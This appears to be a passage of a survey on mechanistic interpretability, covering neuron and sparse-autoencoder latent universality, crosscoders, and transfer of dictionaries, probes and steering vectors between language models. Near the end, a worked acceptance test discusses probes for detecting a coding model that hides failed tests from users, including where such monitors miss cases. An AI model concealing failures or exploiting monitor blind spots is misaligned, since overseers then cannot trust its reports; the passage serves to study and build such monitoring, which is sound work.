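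In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested five GPT-2 language models that differed only in their random seed. They ran the models on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models. They called a neuron universal if these correlations averaged more than 0.5 above the average for randomly rotated layers. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 were universal by this measure, a little over 1%. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model.

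The models had the same architecture, data and objective, which should have made matching as easy as possible. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, but a low share at this threshold still means that most individual neurons have no close counterpart in a model that differs only in its seed. The few neurons that do have one seem to matter, since *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which also studied five GPT-2 models, reports that switching off universal neurons significantly worsens the model's predictions. It also reports that these neurons appear early in training and that over 80% of them remain universal at later checkpoints.

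Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They counted pairs of neurons that were each other's best match. The number of matches grew with the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many neurons would have three to five times as many matches, but the share of its neurons that matched would fall by half or more. Untrained networks had few matches and did not show this trend, nor did trained networks when the inputs were misaligned.

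The vision models had learned from different objectives, including matching images with captions, filling in hidden parts of images and generating images. Some neurons therefore recur even when the objective changes, which is direct evidence that some individual features are task-independent. But each comparison paired a model that generates images with one that doesn't, so the experiment doesn't measure how many more neurons would have matched if the objectives had been the same.

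Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share by *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several features. In their model, the rth most important feature has an importance proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1. Each of the most important features has a neuron mostly dedicated to it, and these neurons match across networks. The other features share neurons in combinations that differ between networks. Larger networks isolate more features, but the number of features they mix grows faster. On this account, an unmatched neuron doesn't imply an unmatched feature, because the second network may represent the same feature across several neurons.

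### Matching the latents of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem by separating the mixed features into latents. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstructed activations. If two autoencoders are trained on the same layer of the same network, researchers can compare these directions by cosine similarity. Different networks have unrelated axes, and often different numbers of units, so researchers have to match their latents by when they are active.

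Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether matched latents are also arranged similarly. They paired latents by activation correlation, then compared the decoder directions using SVCCA. SVCCA discards directions with little variance, finds the combinations of the remaining ones that correlate best between the two spaces, and averages those correlations. For a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B and one of its Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA, which compares the distances between latents, gave a lower score of 0.195, still far above the 0.0004 for random pairings.

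These scores describe a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, kept only pairs whose most activating tokens shared a keyword, and dropped latents that were matched to the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. The models in each comparison also used the same tokenizer and were closely related. The result is good evidence that some latents have counterparts and that those counterparts are similarly arranged, but it doesn't show that most latents have counterparts.

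Latents in two models can also be active on much the same tokens even though their directions are arranged differently in each model. In some layers, matched pairs had an average activation correlation of about 0.6, but the SVCCA score comparing the arrangement of their directions was only about 0.03.

### When the autoencoder causes the mismatch

Latents can go unmatched even between two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network, so the unmatched latents aren't necessarily features that only one network has. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately with the Hungarian algorithm,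 and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% in a larger autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the others. Many unshared latents were nonetheless easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in the second dictionary responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words.

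Two networks with identical features could match on fewer than half their autoencoder latents, because autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different latents. Before attributing a low match rate to differences between the networks, researchers need to train several autoencoders on each network and measure how well these match each other. They also need to use the same matching rule within each network as between networks. Paulo and Belrose's 42% match rate comes from comparing the latents' directions, so it can't serve as a baseline for latents matched by activation correlation.

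In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated why latents fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the matching rule was more lenient, since it ignored the encoder and allowed several latents to match the same one.

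The unstable latents pointed in different directions from run to run, but together they occupied much the same low-dimensional region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial dataset with 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions can describe points in the same plane, and autoencoders trained from different seeds learn different sets. Two dictionaries may therefore cover the same region without having any latents in common there.

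In a separate test on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any latents were stable, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. Interpretability is therefore not a substitute for checking stability.

### Attempts to make latents reproducible

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. How an autoencoder limits the number of active latents matters more than the amount of training data. The standard L1 method penalizes the total size of the latents' activations, while TopK keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents. HierarchicalTopK trains with several such limits at once, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

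| Type of autoencoder | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The L1 autoencoder was by far the most stable but reproduced the activations least accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling the latents from several TopK runs, removing near-duplicates and starting a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK dictionary. This method requires training several autoencoders first.

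A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct accurately without learning reproducible latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type trained on Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the larger run, but only 2% of its latents passed Paulo and Belrose's test against that run. With 50 million tokens, 29% passed.

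Even these figures may overstate the agreement. In two of the paper's three examples of matched pairs, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two had started from the same random weights. The paper also proves that the latents must eventually agree if the data and optimisation are good enough and every best solution has the same latents. Gerasimov and colleagues' plane doesn't meet the last condition, so no amount of data would determine which directions to use there.

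Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. Among latents still in use after training, the share that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the configuration they studied most closely, the penalty also cut the number in use from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of recurring latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, which is proportionally a much smaller increase than the rise in their share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have a similar effect.

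High cosine similarity may also be the wrong goal. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) removes each of two matched latents in turn and checks whether the network's output changes in the same way. This test is more relevant than cosine similarity for anyone who plans to edit a feature. In DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### One dictionary for two models

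A *crosscoder* avoids matching separate dictionaries by learning one dictionary for two models at once. Each latent j has a single activation fⱼ(x) for input x but a separate decoder direction for each model:

h_A(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼᴬ and h_B(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼᴮ.

A latent counts as shared if both of its decoder directions are long, because it then helps to reconstruct both models' activations. If one direction is close to zero, the latent appears to be exclusive to the other model. Researchers often use this method to compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with a chat model made by training the base model further on conversations. Latents exclusive to the chat model would be candidates for what the further training added.

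Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the usual training penalty can make shared features look exclusive. The L1 penalty charges each latent

fⱼ(x) (‖dⱼ^base‖ + ‖dⱼ^chat‖),

which encourages short decoder directions as well as low activations. Suppose that when a latent has an activation of 1, the ideal decoder length is 1 for the chat model and 0.1 for the base model. If the penalty has a weight of 0.2, training chooses the length d for the base model that minimises (0.1 − d)² + 0.2d, which is zero. For the chat model, the best length is 0.9. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has the feature too, only more weakly. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

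The other problem, *latent decoupling*, occurs when the crosscoder splits a shared feature in two. A shared latent with an activation of 1 and two decoder directions of length 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate latents, one for the base model and one for the chat model, would also add 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

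To detect both problems, they took each chat-only latent and found the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

minimise over β: Σ ‖β fⱼ(x) dⱼ^chat − h^base(x)‖².

They divided this β by the corresponding value for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They repeated the calculation on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, and then on the part it misses, to find which problem caused the error. Most of the 3,176 latents that an L1 crosscoder had labelled chat-only in Gemma 2 2B were not specific to the chat model.

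Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK largely corrected the errors. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of latents active across a batch of inputs, so it doesn't directly penalise the length of the decoder directions. Splitting a shared feature into two latents would also use two of the limited places. Minder and colleagues then added chat-only latents to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first few words of a response, the half of the latents with the most one-sided decoder lengths closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, decoder length didn't predict which latents mattered.

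### What chat training added

Many of the chat-only latents concerned how to respond to a user. Several related to refusal and had different triggers, such as requests for harmful instructions or remarks based on stereotypes. Others were active when the user stated something false, left out necessary information or asked for a summary. One was over three times as active for a user's question about when the model had been scared as for one about when people are scared. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends.

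These are plausible effects of a change in objective, because a base model has little need to distinguish questions about itself from questions about people in general. But chat training also brings new data, including turn markers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the objective. Crosscoders also can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that chat training has made active in different circumstances. The dictionary is also incomplete, since over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the model's behaviour as the part it captured.

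### Differences between model families

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied the method to models with different architectures. The risk here is instead that an ordinary crosscoder will miss features exclusive to one model. It learns them slowly because a latent that helps reconstruct both models reduces the error twice. They therefore reserved some latents for each model in advance and prevented those latents from reconstructing the other model. In an artificial test with known features, this recovered more of the exclusive features but usually produced more false positives.

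In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, one of Qwen's exclusive latents controlled agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen's answer about Tiananmen Square resemble propaganda, and suppressing it made the answer more truthful. Llama had an exclusive latent for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an exclusive latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened it, the model refused to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. When they suppressed it, the model tried to recite protected works but mostly made the text up, so the latent controlled refusal, not memory of the text.

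To check exclusivity without the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate each latent's direction, steered both models, and had another model judge how similar the effects were. All the latents described above received the maximum exclusivity score. A poor map could also produce that score, and Jiralerspong and Bricken don't treat it as definitive.

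They stress that most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend the method for finding candidates to test. The results also vary with the random seed. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and narrower latents about Chinese politics in only two or three. Calling the Communist Party latent exclusive to Qwen means only that Llama has no single direction corresponding to it. Llama may still encode the party's positions.

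Training a joint dictionary can also improve the matches. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between four models' latents 1.8 times as high as those from matching separate dictionaries afterwards.

### Which features match

The neurons that match most often are selective. Gurnee and colleagues' universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons with a single meaning. Some responded to a particular letter, to medical text or to a comma in the previous token, and one made the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. In Dravid and colleagues' larger models, the matching neurons were even more selective and more often specialised in subjects such as code and mathematics.

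Latents that recur tend to represent phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "phrase" in 32% of the automatic descriptions of stable latents but only 4% of those of unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 11% of descriptions for stable latents and 39% for unstable ones. Lan and colleagues likewise found high similarity between two Pythia models for groups of latents about emotions (0.83), countries (0.72) and the calendar (0.65). Between two Gemma models, however, the countries group was not significantly more similar than random pairings. Lan and colleagues also found that the middle layers matched best and the first layer didn't match at all.

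Some simple features do match, such as one that responds to a comma in the previous token. How often a latent is active and how much it contributes seem to matter more than simplicity. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that were active least often were the least likely to recur, and Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. Losing these latents matters little for most purposes, but a feature that responds only to an unusual trigger would also be active very rarely, so a researcher looking for one may be searching among the latents that are hardest to reproduce.

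## Reusing dictionaries, probes and steering vectors on another model

Interpreting a new model from scratch takes a lot of compute, because training a sparse autoencoder and checking what its latents respond to can mean running the model on billions of tokens. Reusing the tools from an earlier model would take much less, and how well this works depends partly on where features come from.

If features are mostly task-independent, two models have the same features in different coordinates, and a learned map between their activations should be enough to transfer any dictionary, probe or steering vector. If features depend on the objective, these tools should keep working on whatever the old and new training have in common, but fail on what the new training changed, which is often what people most want to examine.

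Researchers can apply a tool unchanged to a fine-tuned version of the same model, fit a linear map between two models, align a new model with an existing labelled dictionary, or train one dictionary for several models from the start. Each option takes more work than the one before it.

### Applying a dictionary to a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so the activations often stay in roughly the same coordinates. Reusing a dictionary then requires new data only for testing. The usual test replaces the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) did this with an autoencoder trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The replacement raised the loss by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model, a difference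 of only 0.023. But the test text came from web pages, and predicting those requires little of what chat training added.

*Gemma Scope* (2024) describes a more relevant test, on 1,024 responses written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Autoencoders trained on the base model raised the loss by a small amount, only slightly more than those trained on the chat model, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight of existing features and also adds some new ones that hardly affect the next token. If so, a dictionary trained on the base model would miss the new features, but this would have little effect on the loss.

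Refusal may be an example. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares base autoencoders for Gemma with chat versions, which were trained further on conversations. The two had similar losses, but the direction that controls refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its reconstruction by the chat autoencoder and only 0.86 with the base one's. Even at the best scale, the base reconstruction leaves about 26% of the direction's squared length unexplained, compared with 4% for the chat reconstruction. The task-relative view predicts this difference, although one direction is not much evidence. A fairer test would also include directions that chat training did not change.

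Sometimes a whole dictionary trained on a base model fails on the chat model, as happened with the first Gemma 2B, whose weights changed more than usual during chat training. Base dictionaries can also fail on tokens with exceptionally large activations, such as the token that marks the start of a text.

When fine-tuning mainly reuses old features, a dictionary trained on the base model can still be useful for studying the fine-tuned one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on the base version of GPT-4o, to study misalignment in later versions of the model. Minder and colleagues found that many features that look new after chat training were already in the base model.

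### Fitting a linear map between two models

To connect two models from different families, researchers run both on the same text and fit a map that predicts one model's activations from the other's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

The text needs no labels, but probes and steering vectors have to cross the map in different ways. A steering vector δ is a difference between two activations, so the constant b cancels and the vector becomes Mδ. A probe computes a score w·h_A. To use it on model B, one has to translate B's activations back with a reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Apart from a constant, the score is then

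w·(N h_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B,

so the probe's direction becomes Nᵀw. Suppose B represents the same quantity as A at twice the scale. A push of 1 in A corresponds to a push of 2 in B, whereas a probe weight of 1 in A has to become ½ in B.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) steers large models with vectors mapped from small ones, and keeps the map's constant term when mapping them. This adds the same offset to every vector, which could make unrelated steering vectors look more alike than they are.

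Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between three chat models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 neutral texts, then moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to each of the others, which gave 12 comparisons. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. They compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

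The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. If a model's own probe scores 0.97, keeping 85% means scoring 0.90. Steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. They call this a tendency because nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds set in advance.

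Part of the loss may come from the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A map can therefore look adequate on the kind of text used to fit it but be much worse on text about the concept being studied.

A direction that works as a probe may be a poor steering vector, even in its original model. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, steering with the best truthfulness probe changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. So a transferred direction needs a separate test for each use, such as probing or steering.

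Within one model family, probes and steering vectors seem to transfer well. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between models of different sizes. For example, they moved vectors that change the language of a response from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model, and the vectors worked there. Whole autoencoders did not transfer without further training, but starting from a transferred one cut the training needed by up to half.

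Fitting the map doesn't even require activations. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits it to the vectors each model uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores. Once mapped, steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 mostly had similar effects on the 8B version. The two models must share tokens, so this method is most practical within a model family.

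### Translating without paired data

All the activation maps above require running both models on the same inputs. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) cites a method by Jha and colleagues that translates between representation spaces without paired examples. It relies on *cycle consistency*, meaning that translating a representation into the other space and back should return the original.

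Cycle consistency alone cannot identify the right translation. A map that swapped "cat" with "treaty" would be cycle-consistent if the reverse map swapped them back. Finding the correct translation also requires the two spaces to share enough distinctive structure that the wrong maps don't fit. Successful unpaired translation is therefore stronger evidence of a shared geometry than a map fitted to pairs. But someone who wants to reuse a tool still needs paired data to check that "cat" ended up in the right place, even though fitting the map required none.

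### Aligning a new model with a labelled dictionary

Puri and colleagues connect each new model to a dictionary that already has labels, so they don't have to label the new model itself. The dictionary is an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 labelled latents. They run Gemma and the new model on 500,000 text sequences, record each unit's highest activation in each sequence, and find the rotation that best matches the two sets of activations. A latent labelled "chess" then corresponds to a direction in the new model.

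Puri and colleagues tested retrieval on 454 neurons in a chat version of Llama whose meanings they had already checked. Given texts about a neuron's concept, the method nearly always ranked that neuron first. Results were weaker on a harder test, which checked for 100 random latents whether the translated direction picked out the same texts as the original latent. The average precision, which is high only if the top of the ranking contains mostly the right texts, was between 0.36 and 0.49. Chance was 0.046, so the translation works, but many of the texts it ranks highly are wrong.

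Similar patterns appear in a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that ordinary concepts such as chess and dreams survive training for reasoning, but it doesn't show that the old labels cover anything that training added.

Another approach connects models through a shared space. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) built such a space from four language models, froze it, and attached OLMo 2 7B by training only a linear map in each direction on unlabelled text. Probes trained on the first four models then worked on OLMo with an average AUROC of 0.959, close to their 0.966 on the original models. But the bias probe scored only 0.853 on OLMo, compared with at least 0.956 on each of the original models. The paper doesn't compare these results with probes trained on OLMo itself, so it isn't clear whether OLMo encodes bias less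 distinctly or the maps lose it.

Some models can't be included in the shared space. Before building it, Kim and colleagues mapped each candidate's activations to a reference model and tested how often the mapped activations could be matched to the right text out of 4,096. Each candidate's success rate was either at least 90% or at most 5%, and they kept only the successful ones. But passing this sort of test doesn't guarantee that the shared space preserves everything important. OLMo's activations could be matched to the right text more than 99% of the time, even though mapping them into the shared space and back lost about a quarter of their variance.

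Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, expect the alignment to be incomplete and examine what it leaves out. They train a dictionary on a panel of four models, then fit a decoder that predicts a new model's activations from the panel's latents. For Qwen 2.5, 73% of the variance remained unexplained, compared with 53% when Qwen was in the panel. Because the latents are computed only from the panel's activations, an active latent shows that the panel models detect something in the text, but the new model may not detect it.

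Wu and Che then train a second dictionary on what the old one leaves unexplained. In one test, they fine-tuned models to promote a fictional dessert brand or argue for outdated astronomy, and ranked the second dictionary's latents by how much more active they were when the model showed the planted behaviour. The top latent matched that behaviour. In these cases, the effects of the new training appeared in what the old dictionary missed. However, the planted behaviours were artificial, and Wu and Che knew which transcripts to compare.

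### Training one dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues introduced SharedSAE in September 2026. It gives several models the same numbered list of latents, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. If latent 8,319 responds to the word "free" in one model, it should respond to "free" in all of them, although each model has its own direction for that latent.

Training needs activations for the same piece of text in every model, but tokenizers divide text differently. One might make "1989" a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The method goes through the text with all the tokenizers in parallel and extends whichever span is shortest until every span contains the same characters. It then takes each model's activations at the last token of the span. About 93% of spans were a single token in every model. The method rarely failed, and mostly did so on very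 long numbers and on scripts such as Khmer, where a single character can take several tokens.

The models then jointly choose which latents to use. Each encoder produces an activation for every latent, and the method divides these by their overall length before adding them up:

votes = Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖,

where a_m is the list of latent activations for model m. Suppose two models have activations of (12, 5, 0) and (0, 400, 300) for three latents, and the method keeps two. Adding the raw numbers would select the second and third latents, which is simply the second model's choice. After normalisation the votes are about (0.92, 1.18, 0.60), so it keeps the first and second. Without this step, Gemma's large activations gave it 93% of the vote in an early run.

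In half of the training steps, only one model, chosen at random, selects the latents. This prepares each encoder for ordinary use, when the other models aren't running.

Finally, each decoder must reconstruct its own model's activations from that model's latents and also from every other model's. When the latents come from another model, the method first rescales them for each token to match the overall size of the target model's latents for that token. The loss sums both kinds of reconstruction error.

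Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on base models with between one and two billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The autoencoder has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active for each token. When each model selected its own latents, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of the 83.1% explained by separate autoencoders. Latents selected by one model explained about 75% of another model's variance. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the rescaling used the size of the target model's own latent activations, which would be unknown if only the source model were running. In an earlier, smaller run, using a fixed scale instead reduced the equivalent figure from 60% to 55%.

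Earlier shared dictionaries did worse. SPARC, which also selects latents jointly across models, explained 61% of the variance when each model selected them independently. USAE, in which a randomly chosen model encodes each batch, explained 76%.

SharedSAE's reconstructions also preserved most of the models' ability to predict text. They recovered 95.7% of the performance loss caused by replacing the activations with their average, compared with 96.3% for separate autoencoders. The difference was larger when Ognev and colleagues measured how far the reconstructions shifted the whole distribution of predictions. For Qwen, the shift was 0.309 with SharedSAE and 0.186 with the separate autoencoder.

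### How much of the agreement comes from training

SharedSAE's loss rewards latents that agree across models, so the agreement it finds is partly a product of training. Such agreement can be misleading. In SPARC, the median correlation between the models' latent activations was 0.94 when latents were selected jointly, but zero when they were selected separately for each model, mainly because many latents outside a heavily used core no longer matched.

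For SharedSAE, the median correlation was still 0.79 when latents were selected separately for each model. On average, 59 of the 128 latents selected for a token were the same in all four models, compared with about three by chance. On Wikipedia, which wasn't part of the dictionary's training data, the correlation was 0.72. Agreement therefore doesn't require selecting latents jointly when the dictionary is used, or using text from the same source as the training data.

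When Ognev and colleagues trained a version without cross-reconstruction, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the share of one model's variance explained by another's latents fell from 60% to 4%. Rewarding cross-reconstruction evidently produced some of the agreement and nearly all of the ability to exchange latents between models. Training pressure also affected the remaining correlation, because the models' latents were still selected jointly.

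The meanings of latents are a more independent check, because the loss doesn't include them. Ognev and colleagues described each of 90 latents once per model, using its strongest activations in that model. For 88 of them, all four descriptions named the same concept. But these latents had been chosen partly for their correlation across models, so they aren't a representative sample. In a separate sample, only about 11% of the shared descriptions passed a strict test of clarity, about the same as for ordinary autoencoders.

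Matched latents agree less in their effects than in their meanings. When Ognev and colleagues strengthened the same latent in two models and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most in each, the median overlap was 19%. Mismatched latents had no overlap, so the overlap is a real effect, and differences in vocabulary make 19% an underestimate. In a smaller test, strengthening latents for topics such as geology moved several models towards the topic, but strengthening latents that detected particular words never produced those words. A shared label is therefore good evidence about what activates a latent, but weaker evidence about how it affects the model's output.

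After removing the selection step, Ognev and colleagues found only 24 latents that responded in a single model, but this doesn't show that exclusive features are rare. Their method rewards shared latents and, unlike Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder, reserves no space for exclusive ones. Exclusive features could be in the fifth of the variance that SharedSAE doesn't explain. All four models also learned to predict the next token, so their agreement is weak evidence about models trained on other objectives.

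### Attaching a new model

To add a model later, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything they have already trained, then train an encoder and decoder for the new model on the same aligned text. The latents keep their existing descriptions. They compared this method with their own versions of Puri and colleagues' linear alignment and Wu and Che's decoder-only method, both applied to SharedSAE. The figures are the variance explained as a share of what a separate autoencoder explains.

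| Method of attachment | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| Linear alignment | 69.2% | 67.0% |
| New decoder only | 79.5% | 88.1% |

The result on Qwen3.5 is encouraging because its architecture differs from that of the original four models. However, good reconstruction during training can hide a failure. In one run, the original models selected all the latents while Qwen3.5's encoder was training, and the reconstruction looked good. When Qwen3.5 had to select latents alone, the reconstruction explained only 35% of the variance. Having it select latents alone during training raised this to 78%.

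The chat version of Llama 3.2 1B reached 100.6% of the performance of its own autoencoder. Ognev and colleagues take this to mean that labels from base models also apply to the chat model. But this test again used educational web pages, so it shows only that chat training did not damage the representation of ordinary text. The dictionary may still lack latents for what the model does in conversation.

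### Why a good average can hide a missing feature

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance on those tokens. If a transferred dictionary loses the feature completely, the share of variance the dictionary explains falls by about 0.001 percentage points, say from 80% to 79.999%. If the loss of the feature also raises the prediction loss by 1, a large error, on every token where the feature should be active, the average prediction loss rises by 0.0001. That is less than 1/200 of the 0.023 difference between Gemma's base and chat models.

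Maps and dictionaries also tend to capture rare features less well, because both are fitted to reduce the average error, and a feature that is rarely active, or that changes the activations only slightly, contributes little to that average. Features that matter for safety may well be like this. For example, a model might conceal mistakes only in unusual situations, and the more unusual they are, the less researchers can learn from a general test about whether the tool still works.

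### A worked acceptance test

Suppose a company uses a dictionary and a probe to detect when its coding model is about to hide a failed test from the user. The company has trained the model further on programming tasks and wants to keep using both tools. The dictionary still explains 80% of the variance on web text, but that isn't enough to justify trusting it to help detect this behavior.

The company should first decide what would count as failure, then collect examples from the new model's work. These should include ordinary work, cases where the model hides a failed test, and near misses, such as honest reports of failed tests. The company should group the examples by setting, such as final answers, reasoning, and messages to other agents. It should exclude any example used to fit the map or choose the probe's threshold.

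| What to measure | Compare it with | Reason to reject the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and prediction loss, on web text and on the new model's own work | The same measurements on the old model | The new model's own work is reconstructed much less well |
| Share of hidden failures detected, at a fixed rate of false alarms | A probe trained on the new model, and a classifier that sees only the text | It misses many more cases in any one setting |
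| Effect of steering, at a fixed effect on unrelated text | The new model's own steering vector, a random vector, and a map fitted to shuffled pairs | It does little better than the random or shuffled control |
| Individual examples where reconstruction has become worst | The same examples on the old model | The worst examples have a theme in common |

The steering controls follow *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which also tests its maps on concepts whose words share no stems with the words used to fit them. The text classifier serves the same purpose as Garg's baselines, because a probe that only detects the word "failed" would work on almost any model. Passing at an earlier layer isn't enough for a tool that reads a late layer, because *Convergence Without Understanding* reports much less agreement after models reach a decision.

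Now suppose the test includes 300 hidden failures, 270 in final answers and 30 in reasoning. The transferred probe detects 90% of them overall, and a probe trained on the new model detects 95%. Despite this small gap, the transferred probe does poorly in reasoning, where it detects only 6 of the 30 failures and the new probe detects 27. In final answers, the transferred probe detects 264 of 270, so the company can keep it for those, but it needs a new one for reasoning.

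The number of examples limits what even a perfect result would establish. If a probe detected all 30 cases in reasoning, it could still miss about 10% of such cases, at the 95% confidence level. With 300 cases and no misses, this falls to about 1%. The company also has to test many ordinary responses to measure the false-alarm rate. If hidden failures occur once in 10,000 responses, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 ordinary responses with no false alarms.

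Training a few new probes for the most important features, to compare with the old ones, takes much less work than training and labelling a new dictionary. The comparison shows whether a failure comes from the transfer or from the new model. The company can't do this for behaviours it hasn't thought of, because it has no examples of them. For those, the most useful evidence is probably in the examples that the old dictionary now reconstructs worst, which someone has to read individually.

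## Looking for a network's goal in its representations

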